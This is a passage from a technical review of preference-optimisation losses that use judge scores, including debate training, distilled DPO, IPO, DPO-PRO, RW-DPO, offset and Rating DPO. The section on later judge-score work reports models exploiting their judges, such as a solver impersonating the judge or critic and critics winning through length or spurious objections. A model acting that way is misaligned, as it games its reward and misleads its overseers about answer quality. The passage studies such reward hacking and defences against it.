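A judge who hears only one side has less information, so the researchers also tried two fairer comparisons. In one, consultants argued for each answer separately and the researchers averaged the verdicts. In the other, the judge read both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant had seen the other's.

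| What the judge read | Judge accuracy across checkpoints (%) |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68 |
| Two consultants, separately | 72 |
| Two consultants, together | 75 |
| A debate | 77 |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from the judge seeing both sides. Replies seemed to add little, and the judge was just as accurate on one-turn debates, where neither side could answer the other.

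The one-turn test also isolates the effect of training, because a one-turn debate and a pair of consultants look the same to the judge, and the models differ only in whether they trained against an opponent. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, though the difference from the last consultancy checkpoint was not statistically significant.

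The trained debater quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than the supervised model. The consultant appeared to quote less, and 98 per cent of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. When an untrained GPT-4o replaced the original judge, the debate checkpoints' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for the consultants was only 0.51, so some of what they had learnt probably worked only on the judge they trained with.

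### Graded scores against plain DPO

Training against an opponent could explain all of these results, whatever the loss. But Arnesen and colleagues also ran one round of training with four versions of the label. One was plain DPO, which always marked the speech with the judge's higher confidence as better. The other three used the loss above, with the score equal to the judge's confidence *C*, its logarithm log *C*, or its log-odds log(*C*/(1 − *C*)).

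The choice of score determines which improvements count most. With raw confidence, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as one from 0.7 to 0.8. With the logarithm, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as one from 0.4 to 0.8, because both double the confidence. With log-odds, a rise from 0.9 to 0.988 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Score used in training | Wins against supervised model (%) | Wins against plain DPO (%) | Wins against raw confidence (%) |
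|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 76 | 71 | 42 |
| Logarithm | 79 | 67 | 41 |

All three graded versions beat plain DPO by a statistically significant margin, and raw confidence did best. Raw confidence also fits the purpose well because, if the judge is calibrated, a policy that maximises the judge's average confidence in its side also maximises how often that side appears to be right. Maximising log-odds instead rewards a policy heavily for making an almost certain win slightly more certain.

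This is direct evidence for graded scores, but plain DPO differed from the graded versions in overall strength as well as in grading. It gave every preferred speech a weight of 1, whereas the researchers chose γ so that the preferred speeches had the same total weight in all three graded versions. Conservative DPO, which gives every pair the same soft label, could have separated the two effects if that label had matched the average label in the graded versions, but the researchers didn't run it. They describe plain DPO as the case in which γ is infinite, which suggests that that run kept the SFT term, but they don't say so.

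They also measured only win rates in this comparison, so we don't know whether debaters trained with plain DPO would have made the judge equally accurate. This particular loss produced more persuasive debaters after one round, but the rise in judge accuracy is evidence for debate training rather than for the loss.

The result is the opposite of the one with PaLM 2, where plain DPO matched or beat the soft-label loss. The data may explain the difference. Most soft labels on the popular datasets in the PaLM 2 study were close to 1, so hard labels discarded little information. In the debate experiment, both speeches in a pair came from the same model at the same point in the same argument, so many pairs must have been close and hard labels would have discarded more.

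### Later work with judge scores

A later project, *InspireDebate* (2025), rates debate speeches on several subjective and objective dimensions, but uses the ratings only to pick the winner of each pair for ordinary DPO.

Graded scores don't help if the policy learns to fool the judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on grade-school maths using a judge that had no reference answers. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 20 per cent. As in consultancy, there was no opponent to point out the errors.

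In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether an opponent prevents this. They used reinforcement learning instead of DPO to train a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class in two roles at once. As the solver, it answered a hard maths problem, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the answer was correct.

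Their reward was also graded. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The score moves in steps of 0.125, so it is coarser than a token probability, but reinforcement learning can use it without turning it into a preference between two answers.

Kenton and colleagues scored individual turns much as the 2024 debate experiment did. For each problem, they picked one turn at random, kept the earlier turns fixed, and sampled several responses. They continued each response to a verdict but trained only on the sampled responses. The branched debates of 2024 collect data on every turn of the target debater, but the number of debates doubles with each turn. In Kenton and colleagues' method, the number stays the same however long the exchange is.

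Without a critic, the solver soon learnt to exploit the judge. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers contained remarks impersonating the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6 and then held steady. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. The 2-point difference in the peaks is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because without known answers a developer can't tell when to stop training.

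They also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding only the one it preferred. The solver exploited the judge faster than when the judge assessed solutions one at a time. This preliminary test changed both what the judge saw and how finely it scored, so it does not isolate the value of grading. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that a direct comparison is harder to fool than separate scores.

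The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it won almost every time by writing at great length, until the team limited it to between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment on easier maths problems in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learnt to win with spurious objections. Rebuttals made no difference with the normal judge, much as in the debates about short stories, but they helped when the team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict.

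*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied debate as a source of reward labels without training the debaters. Kenton and colleagues summarise its finding as debate helping only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) still described preventing the exploitation of judges as an open challenge. It tested panels of judges, varying their size, diversity and the rule for combining their verdicts.

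## Matching the score gap by squared error, and guarding against a wrong judge

The soft-label loss pulls the model margin towards η times the judge's score gap. A squared error does this more directly. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) call this distillation because training copies a reward model's scores into the policy. They also studied how to protect the policy when those scores are wrong.

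### The squared-error loss

For one pair, the loss of distilled DPO is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}=\big(m-\eta\,(s_1-s_2)\big)^2$$

Fisch and colleagues set η to 1. The squared loss is zero when the margin equals the rescaled gap, which is also where the soft-label loss has its minimum. The slope of the squared loss with respect to the margin is 2(*m* − η(*s*₁ − *s*₂)), so its size is twice the distance between the margin and the rescaled gap.

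At η = 0.25 and margin 1, the target minus the margin is −0.5 for pair A and +1.25 for pair B. The forces are therefore −1 and +2.5, compared with −0.109 and +0.174 under the soft-label loss. Adjusting the learning rate can offset an overall factor, so the ratio of the two forces matters more than their sizes. Squared error pushes pair B 2.5 times as hard as pair A, compared with 1.6 times under the soft-label loss.

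The two losses differ most at wide gaps, where the soft-label force weakens. At η = 1, pair B's target margin is 9. If its margin reaches 12, the soft-label loss pulls it back with a force of about 0.0001, while squared error pulls with a force of 6.

This strength becomes a weakness when a score is badly wrong. Suppose the judge mistakenly scores two equally good answers 10 and 1. At η = 1 and a margin of 0, squared error pushes them apart 4.5 times as hard as it pushes pair A. For the soft-label loss, the ratio is only 1.3.

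Squared error is the natural choice if the judge's gaps equal the true gaps plus normally distributed noise. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from that assumption and treats the hard label as separate evidence. Its ML-RDPO loss is the DPO loss plus the squared error divided by twice the noise variance. With a variance of 1 and η at 0.25, the DPO term moves pair A's target from 0.5 to about 0.81 and pair B's from 2.25 to 2.34. The derivation assumes that the label and the scores are independent given the answers, which is false when the label only records which answer scored higher, as in LLM-jp-4. Even so, ML-RDPO did better than distilled DPO on average across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues also found squared error weak in offline training.

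### Degenerate policies

Fisch and colleagues turned to distillation because of how DPO can behave when labels are few. In the case they consider, no answer appears in more than one pair and the policy is flexible enough to set each answer's probability separately, so DPO can increase each margin without affecting the others.

As in Liu and colleagues' example with three answers, the policy can minimise the DPO loss while writing text that nobody has compared. Here it could write such text almost all the time, and the preferred answers would have a combined probability of one in a billion. The assumptions are extreme, but many real datasets have one label per pair, and the policy has far more parameters than the dataset has pairs.

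To see where the probability might go, they analysed a crude language model that chooses each word independently. Suppose the preferred answer is "the film was truly good" and the rejected one is "the film was truly bad". The four shared words cancel in the margin, so DPO only makes "good" more likely and "bad" less likely. With enough training, the most probable five-word answer is "good" repeated five times. The preferred sentence becomes improbable because its other four words have lost probability. Real language models take word order into account, but Razin and colleagues also found that pairs with similar internal representations lost the most probability.

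Distillation partly fixes this, because a finite target sets a definite ratio between the probabilities of the rejected and preferred answers. But squared error, like the soft-label loss, still lets both probabilities become very small together.

Fisch and colleagues prove that this freedom disappears if the training pairs cover every possible answer. The optimal policy for the RLHF objective has zero loss on every pair. Any policy with zero loss must have the same probability ratio between every two answers as the optimal policy, and since probabilities add up to 1, it must be the optimal policy. The proof requires only a finite score for each answer, not the Bradley–Terry model.

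No dataset covers every answer, but distillation makes it easier to cover more. Distillation needs scores rather than preference labels, so a developer can sample new pairs and have the reward model score them once before training. The reward model can also be larger than the policy.

### IPO as distillation with a constant gap

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues had already used a squared error to stop margins from growing without limit. Their method, IPO, maximises the policy's average probability of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, so even a certain win adds only a finite amount to this objective.

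*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss for one pair as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\big(m-\tfrac12\big)^2$$

IPO is distilled DPO with a score of 1 for every winner, 0 for every loser and η = 0.5. At margin 1, the error is −0.5 for both pairs. For pair A, this happens to match distilled DPO at η = 0.25. For pair B, IPO reduces the margin even though the target based on the judge's scores is 2.25.

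If the labels are random draws and the better answer wins with probability *p*, the average IPO loss is lowest at *p* − ½. With the soft labels from η = 0.25, this target is 0.12 for pair A and 0.40 for pair B, so repeated draws would restore some of the difference. If the labels always pick the higher-scored answer, the target is ½ for both pairs.

A constant target also leads to odd results when comparisons overlap. Suppose *y*₃ beats *y*₂ and *y*₂ beats *y*₁. IPO separates each neighbouring pair by 0.5, so the best and worst answers end up 1 apart. Fisch and colleagues show that adding a comparison in which *y*₃ beats *y*₁ reduces that separation to 0.67, because the new pair also has a target of 0.5. If each answer has its own score, the target for the new pair equals the sum of the other two targets, so adding it changes nothing.

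### Several reward models instead of one

Distillation copies a reward model's mistakes as well as its good judgements. Fisch and colleagues therefore propose training against a family of plausible reward models, *S*, and choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable one:

$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in S}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_\pi)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}$$

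Here *y*_π is an answer from the policy and *y*_ref is one from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues use a similar adversary to derive the SFT term, but theirs can pick any reward function that fits the data reasonably well, whereas here the developer chooses the models in the family. If the family is too small, its members may all share the same mistake, but in too large a family, some member will give a lower score to the answers after any change, and the policy will stay close to the reference.

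Fisch and colleagues find the best policy for each reward model in the family, then choose the one under which the reference policy's answers remain most probable. Their proof swaps the maximum and the minimum, which is valid if every blend of two models in the family also belongs to it. A few separate models do not meet this condition. For example, if two models disagree completely, the safest policy is the reference policy, but applying the theorem would give a policy that is optimal for one of them.

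In practice, they minimise

$$\min_{r\in S}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}(r)\;+\;\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

For each batch, the method computes the squared error against every reward model and trains on the smallest. All margins are zero at the start, so the smallest error belongs to the model with the smallest score gaps, the most cautious one. The KL term reverses the usual order of the two policies. Apart from a constant, it is an SFT loss with weight γ on answers sampled from the reference policy, so it helps prevent the collapse in probability that squared error alone allows.

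### Tests with biased preferences

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences, used it to relabel all the pairs, and treated its preferences as the truth. The longer summary won 61 per cent of the relabelled pairs in which the lengths differed clearly. They selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs from these data, in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. A set with a low percentage wrongly suggests that people prefer short summaries.

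For distilled DPO, they trained a new reward model on each biased set, so distillation used the same preference data as DPO. For the ensemble version, they drew five subsets from each set, in which the longer summary won 20, 40, 50, 60 or 80 per cent of the time, and trained a reward model on each subset. All the policies started from PaLM 2-XS, and they tuned β, or IPO's equivalent, for each method.

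When the longer summary was preferred at most half the time, the distillation methods earned significantly more reward from the oracle than DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the ensemble was generally the best. When the longer summary was preferred more than 60 per cent of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Adding the KL term to ordinary DPO gave no advantage over the distillation methods, so the squared error on scores seems to account for much of the improvement.

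The researchers also recorded which reward model best matched the ensemble policy on each example. When the training data favoured short summaries, the best match was often a model trained on a subset that favoured long ones. The researchers knew that length was the bias and deliberately built the ensemble from models that differed in it. They saw no gain when they instead used checkpoints from a single reward model's training.

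Without an added bias, the differences were small. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge on a dataset of conversations about helpfulness, the ensemble policy beat the supervised model 65.8 per cent of the time, distilled DPO beat it 65.6 per cent of the time and DPO 64.2 per cent. In a direct comparison, distilled DPO and DPO each won 48.2 per cent, and the rest were ties.

### Assuming that the soft label is wrong

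An ensemble requires training several reward models. Kim and colleagues propose a cheaper method, DPO-PRO, which needs only one soft label per pair and a limit on how wrong it might be. An imagined adversary replaces the soft label *p* with another value, *p̂*, to make the loss as large as possible, subject to

$$(\hat p-p)^2\le\rho\,p(1-p)$$

The adversary can move the label by at most δ = √(ρ*p*(1 − *p*)), where the constant ρ sets how much error to allow for. This limit is largest when *p* is one half and falls to zero when the label is certain.

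The soft-label loss is log(1 + e^(−*m*)) + (1 − *p*)*m*. If the margin is positive, the adversary does the most damage by lowering *p* by δ, which adds δ*m*. If the margin is negative, raising *p* by δ adds −δ*m*, which is also positive. As long as neither change takes the label outside the range from 0 to 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{soft}}+\delta\,|m|$$

DPO-PRO thus penalises the policy for preferring either response over the other, and the penalty is larger when the judge's preference is less certain. The table shows the effect at η = 0.25 for the smallest and largest values of ρ that Kim and colleagues tested.

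| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 0.622 | 0.905 |
| Target margin with no adversary | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Largest label error at ρ = 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Target margin at ρ = 0.008 | 0.32 | 1.98 |
| Largest label error at ρ = 0.1 | 0.153 | 0.093 |
| Target margin at ρ = 0.1 | 0 | 1.46 |

With ρ at 0.1, pair A's label could be anything from 0.469 to 0.776. This range includes 0.5, so the loss is lowest when the policy keeps the reference policy's preference. At this ρ, DPO-PRO treats every pair with a soft label between about 0.35 and 0.65 as a tie.

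A hard label makes *p* equal to 1 or 0, so δ is zero and the loss is plain DPO. Nearly certain labels also get little protection. At ρ = 0.1, the target for a soft label of 0.999 falls only from 6.9 to 4.5. DPO-PRO therefore helps if the judge's labels are uncertain on the pairs it is likely to get wrong, but not if it is confidently wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing hard labels first, as conservative DPO does, but this allows for the same amount of error in every pair.

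For their main test, they trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback. They simulated noise by blending each preference probability with its reverse. The table gives win rates against the preferred answers in the dataset, judged first by a reward model and then by GPT-4o-mini. DrDPO is an earlier method that guards against changes in the whole training distribution, including the prompts and answers.

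| Win rates (%) | No noise | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
| DrDPO | 29.4 / 44.9 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 22.0 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |

In Kim and colleagues' own figures, DPO and DrDPO were ahead of DPO-PRO at 30 per cent noise according to both judges. This contradicts their claim that DPO-PRO beat the other methods at every noise level on the reward model's measures.

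DPO-PRO led at 60 per cent, but in that test the labels reversed the true preferences. For example, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.42, and no blended label is more than 0.1 from one half. With ρ at 0.1, DPO-PRO treats all these pairs as ties, so it should leave the policy near its starting point. The result shows that ignoring misleading labels is better than learning from them, but not that DPO-PRO can learn something useful from noisy ones.

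In a second test, a Llama 3 model wrote formulas for deciding which mothers in an Indian health programme should receive calls from health workers. GPT-4o-mini compared the simulated results of each pair of formulas ten times, which gave the soft labels. With ρ at 0.1 and no added noise, DPO won 55.0 per cent of comparisons against formulas from the training data and DPO-PRO won 35.3 per cent. With 30 per cent noise, DPO won 45.0 per cent and DPO-PRO 63.9 per cent. DPO-PRO did much better with corrupted labels than with clean ones, which is strange and may only reflect large variation between runs.

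### Weighting doubtful labels

When a pipeline has only hard labels, it can look for pairs that the policy itself finds implausible. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability weight *w* between 0 and 1. With *m* as the margin for the labelled winner, they model the probability of the recorded label as

$$w\,\sigma(m)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-m)$$

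A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of one half makes the pair irrelevant, and a weight of 0 reverses its label. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability plus a penalty for lowering the weight. The method, RW-DPO, works in three steps:

1. Train a policy with plain DPO.
2. Keep the weight at 1 for every pair whose label the policy agrees with or contradicts only mildly. Lower the weight of the others, with larger reductions for stronger contradictions.
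3. Continue training with the new weights, and repeat the second step.

If the policy's margin for the labelled winner is −1, DPO pushes with a force of 0.731, while RW-DPO with a weight of 0.75 pushes with a force of 0.256. For any weight above one half, the probability of the label keeps rising as the margin grows, so RW-DPO changes how hard training pushes but does not give the margin a finite target.

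Even if the true rewards were known, no method could reliably identify every reversed label, because a reversed label on a close pair would look like an ordinary upset. With η at 0.25, if a label is equally likely to be correct or reversed, the best possible guess from that label alone about whether it was reversed is wrong 38 per cent of the time for pair A and 10 per cent for pair B.

Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, after reversing up to 30 per cent of the labels at random. The table gives the win rate against DPO trained on the original labels, measured by a reward model and averaged over three runs. Conservative DPO used the true reversal rate as ε. PLC-DPO is another recent method that blends each label with its reverse.

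| Win rate (%) | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO maintained its performance as the noise increased, while DPO and conservative DPO became much worse. But it is unclear how much of this came from identifying wrong labels. RW-DPO lowered the weight of only about 30 per cent of the reversed pairs, and at least half of the pairs it flagged had not been reversed. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over reversed and untouched pairs and did just as well. Both methods may have helped partly by weakening the training on pairs that were hard for the policy to fit, whether or not their labels were wrong.

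### The cost of hedging

If the judge is good, protecting against its errors could weaken training for no benefit. The DPO-PRO experiments support this. With clean labels, raising ρ from 0.008 to 0.1 lowered DPO-PRO's win rate on UltraFeedback from 32.6 to 27.2 per cent as measured by the reward model, and from 43.2 to 40.3 per cent as measured by GPT-4o-mini. With ρ at 0.008, DPO-PRO scored about the same as DPO in the GPT-4o-mini evaluation.

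The other methods reduce performance little, if at all. The ensemble of reward models did slightly better than DPO on the helpfulness data, and RW-DPO beat DPO even when nobody had reversed any labels. But in simulations where the true preferences were known, RW-DPO had a higher estimation error than DPO on clean labels (0.178 versus 0.162).

DPO-PRO loses more performance because it lowers the target for every uncertain pair, including those the judge got right. Kim and colleagues used the same β for every method. A smaller β might have recovered some of the loss, but not for the pairs that DPO-PRO treats as ties, because their target is zero whatever β is. RW-DPO adjusts a pair only if the policy contradicts its label, so it interferes less when the labels are good.

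That selectivity works best against random errors. A judge that favours long answers makes the same mistake on thousands of pairs, and a policy trained on its labels learns to favour long answers too. The policy's preferences would then match the wrong labels, so RW-DPO would keep those labels at full weight. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that errors tied to a feature of the answers can mislead the first DPO policy even when they affect a minority of pairs. Fisch and colleagues handled a bias of this kind with an ensemble, but only after identifying the bias and training reward models that favoured length to different degrees.

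## Demanding a larger margin when the score gap is larger

Distilled DPO and the soft-label loss replace the hard label with a target taken from the judge's scores. A developer can instead keep the hard label and put the score gap inside the DPO loss. The label still records only which answer won, but when the score gap is larger, the policy needs a larger model margin to reach the same loss.

### Subtracting an offset

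Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract a number from the margin before computing the loss. The number, called the offset, grows with the score gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODPO}}=-\log\sigma(m-\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\alpha f(s_w-s_l)$$

Here *s_w* and *s_l* are the scores of the better and worse answers, *f* is any increasing function, and α sets the strength of the offset. When α is 0, the method is plain DPO. Viano and colleagues point out that Meta had already used margins like this in training Llama 2, but with only three possible values.

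The offset Δ shifts DPO's loss curve to the right. Under DPO, the force pushing the two answers apart is 1 − σ(*m*), and with the offset it is 1 − σ(*m* − Δ). If the offset is 0.25 times the score gap, it is 0.5 for pair A (scored 7 and 5) and 2.25 for pair B (scored 10 and 1). At a margin of 1, the force is then 0.378 on pair A and 0.777 on pair B, while DPO applies 0.269 to both.

Amini and colleagues describe the offset as a difference that the policy's implicit rewards have to exceed. However, the force on a pair is still one half when the margin reaches the offset, and it stays positive at every larger margin, so the loss for a single pair has no minimum at any finite margin. The offset changes how far a pair has moved by the time training stops. If training continued until the force on every pair fell to 0.01, the margin would be 4.6 for both pairs under DPO, but 5.1 for pair A and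 6.8 for pair B with the offset.

The derivation explains why the loss has no finite minimum. The Bradley–Terry model describes a rater who adds a random error to each reward and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the better answer's total is larger with probability σ(*m*), and larger by more than Δ with probability σ(*m* − Δ). Offset DPO maximises the second probability, so it treats a score gap of 9 as evidence that the totals differ by at least 9. Treating the difference as exactly 9 would mean maximising the probability density at that value, which adds a second term, −log σ(Δ − *m*), to the loss. The loss would then have a finite minimum at *m* = Δ.

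### What the logarithm does

In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues used the logarithm of the score gap as the offset. The offset is negative when the gap is below 1, which lowers the margin required for close pairs. With a gap *g*, the loss is log(1 + *g*e^(−*m*)), and the force at the first step is *g*/(1 + *g*). This force is 0.09 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.67 for a gap of 2, compared with 0.5 under DPO.

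Most of the close pairs in their first experiment must have had negative offsets. They trained GPT2-Large to write positive film reviews, using rewards from a sentiment classifier. Reviews classified as negative scored between 0 and 0.5, and those classified as positive scored between 1.5 and 2. Pairs with the same sentiment therefore differed by less than 0.5, which gives an offset below −0.69. Pairs with opposite sentiments got an offset between 0 and 0.69. So the method mostly reduced the force on pairs that hardly differed, and increased it a little on the rest.

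The researchers trained at 14 values of β with two random seeds and recorded the share of positive reviews and the KL divergence from the starting model. They then looked at the Pareto front, the runs that no other run beat on both measures. With 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, every run on the front used the offset, and with 7,500 pairs two thirds did. In a second experiment, they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to continue toxic prompts with non-toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while the offset version cut it by almost half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods' results were much closer.

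A smaller test compared different offsets on the film reviews. All of them did better than DPO, but the logarithm reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, whereas the plain gap needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. This is probably because the plain gap is never negative, so it pushes every pair at least as hard as DPO does, even when the difference is trivial.

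The third experiment used summaries of Reddit posts that people had graded from 1 to 7, so the smallest gap was 1 and its logarithm was 0. No pair got less force than under DPO, so this is the fairest test of demanding a larger margin when the score gap is larger. GPT-4 compared the two methods on 100 posts at five sampling temperatures, and the offset version won 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 per cent of the time. The standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62 per cent result stands out. The stronger evidence for offset DPO comes from experiments in which it reduced the force on close pairs.

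### Rating DPO

Viano and colleagues arrived at the linear offset by a different route. They assume two sources of information about quality: the unknown reward *r* behind the preference labels, and the judge's rating *r̂*. Their objective adds the two together:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)+\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\hat r(x,y)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The constant β₁ expresses distrust of the ratings, and a smaller value gives them more weight. The exact solution has the same form as in DPO, a reweighted reference policy. Solving it for the unknown reward gives

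$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\hat r(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels log *Z*(*x*), as usual, and leaves the loss of Rating DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(m-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}(s_w-s_l)\Big)$$

This is offset DPO with the plain gap as the offset and α equal to β/β₁. In this derivation, though, the offset is the part of the margin that the ratings already account for, and the labels determine the rest.

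That split works well if the ratings and the labels contain different information, but the loss counts any shared information twice. Suppose the labels are random draws in which the higher-scored answer wins with probability σ(0.25 × gap), and the offset is also 0.25 times the gap. The average loss is then lowest when the margin equals the log-odds plus the offset, which is 1 for pair A and 4.5 for pair B. Both margins are double what the scores justify, and the policy moves as far as it would with half the β. If the higher-scored answer always wins, as in LLM-jp-4, the loss again has no finite minimum.

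### Shrinking the margin instead

The method of *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, GDPO, multiplies the margin where offset DPO subtracts from it. It starts from a soft label *p* and replaces the probability of the better answer with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities, π(*y*₁)^*p* π(*y*₂)^(1−*p*). The worse answer gets the same average with the weights exchanged. When the two averages go into DPO's log-ratio, most of the exponents cancel:

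$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GDPO}}=-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,m\big)$$

The averages are not proper probabilities, because they do not add up to 1 over all pairs of answers. The researchers treat the missing constants as fixed and ignore them.

The force is (2*p* − 1)(1 − σ((2*p* − 1)*m*)), in which the factor 2*p* − 1 appears twice. It weakens the force on a close pair where it multiplies the whole expression, and it scales down the margin inside the logistic function, so the force fades more slowly as the margin grows. The table gives the forces at three margins with η at 0.25.

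| Loss | A, margin 0 | A, margin 1 | A, margin 5 | B, margin 0 | B, margin 1 | B, margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.007 |
| Soft label | 0.122 | −0.109 | −0.371 | 0.405 | 0.174 | −0.089 |
| GDPO | 0.122 | 0.108 | 0.056 | 0.405 | 0.249 | 0.014 |
| Linear offset | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.011 | 0.905 | 0.777 | 0.060 |

GDPO and the soft-label loss are identical at the first step. Once both pairs reach a margin of 5, GDPO pushes the close pair (A) four times as hard as the clear pair (B). If training continued until every force fell to 0.01, pair A would end with a margin of 12.9 and pair B with one of 5.4, although the clear pair should have the larger margin. GDPO therefore pushes harder on clearer preferences only while margins are small. Margins often stay small in practice because training is short.

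On a pair with a soft label of one half, GDPO applies no force, which avoids the updates that the researchers object to in the soft-label loss. But if two answers are about equally good, training should leave them about where the reference policy had them, and applying no force does not ensure that. Because every pair changes the same network, other pairs that teach the policy to favour long answers will also increase its margin for the longer of two equally good answers. If that margin reaches 1, the soft-label loss pulls it back with a force of 0.231, while GDPO leaves it there. At a margin of 0, where no correction is needed, the soft-label force is also 0. So the updates are needless only if drift between equally good answers is harmless. In translation experiments by Chen and colleagues, treating close pairs as ties kept the policy nearer to the reference without hurting quality, which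 suggests that the pull is useful.

GDPO still had a higher win rate than DPO on all six datasets, by 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points against PaLM 2-L and by 0.7 to 6.2 against GPT-4. It also needed a larger β, because shrinking the margin has much the same effect as lowering β. On the planning data, GDPO did best at 0.3 and DPO at 0.1.

The researchers also applied the idea to IPO, where the comparison is cleaner because every version has a finite target. One version made the target proportional to 2*p* − 1, so close pairs had a smaller one. The other kept the same target for all pairs but gave close pairs less weight, by multiplying each pair's loss by (2*p* − 1)². The second version had a higher win rate on all six datasets, for example 87 against 82 per cent on the conversations about harmlessness. All the test answers came from decoding at temperature 0, which probably favours methods that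 strongly emphasise the clear pairs, since accurate probabilities for second-best answers don't affect the output.

### Treating the rating as a second measurement

The maximum-likelihood version of Rating DPO, ML-RDPO, adds the squared error of distilled DPO to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ML\text{-}RDPO}}=-\log\sigma(m)+\frac{\big((s_w-s_l)-m\big)^2}{2V}$$

Here *V* is the variance of the noise in the rating gaps. The squared error grows faster than the DPO term falls, so this loss, unlike Rating DPO's, reaches its minimum at a finite margin for every pair.

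The hard label's contribution depends on *V*. At the minimum, the margin exceeds the score gap by *V* times σ(−*m*). The researchers chose a *V* of 0.01, so the label can move the target by at most 0.01. Their best version is therefore almost exactly distilled DPO with the loss multiplied by 50.

### Why ratings should need less data

Viano and colleagues also prove bounds on how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one, measured by the RLHF objective. For DPO, the known bound is proportional to

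$$\sqrt{C\,E_{\mathrm{labels}}},\qquad E_{\mathrm{labels}}=\frac{R^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

*N* is the number of pairs, *R* is the largest possible reward, |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. *C* measures coverage and is large if some of those policies often generate answers that the source of the training data rarely generated.

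The number of pairs needed for the same guarantee grows exponentially with the reward, by a factor of at least e⁴ (about 55) for each extra unit. This is because random labels carry very little information about a large gap, whereas a rating gives the gap directly.

For Rating DPO, the bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{C\,\min\{E_{\mathrm{labels}},\,E_{\mathrm{ratings}}\}}$$

where *E*_ratings is the average squared error in the judge's score gaps. Good ratings improve on DPO's bound, and bad ones leave it no worse, apart from a constant. The second error does not shrink as the dataset grows, so with enough pairs the labels eventually become the better source.

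The bound for the maximum-likelihood version does shrink with more ratings:

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\min\{R^2e^{R},\,R^2+V\}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}$$

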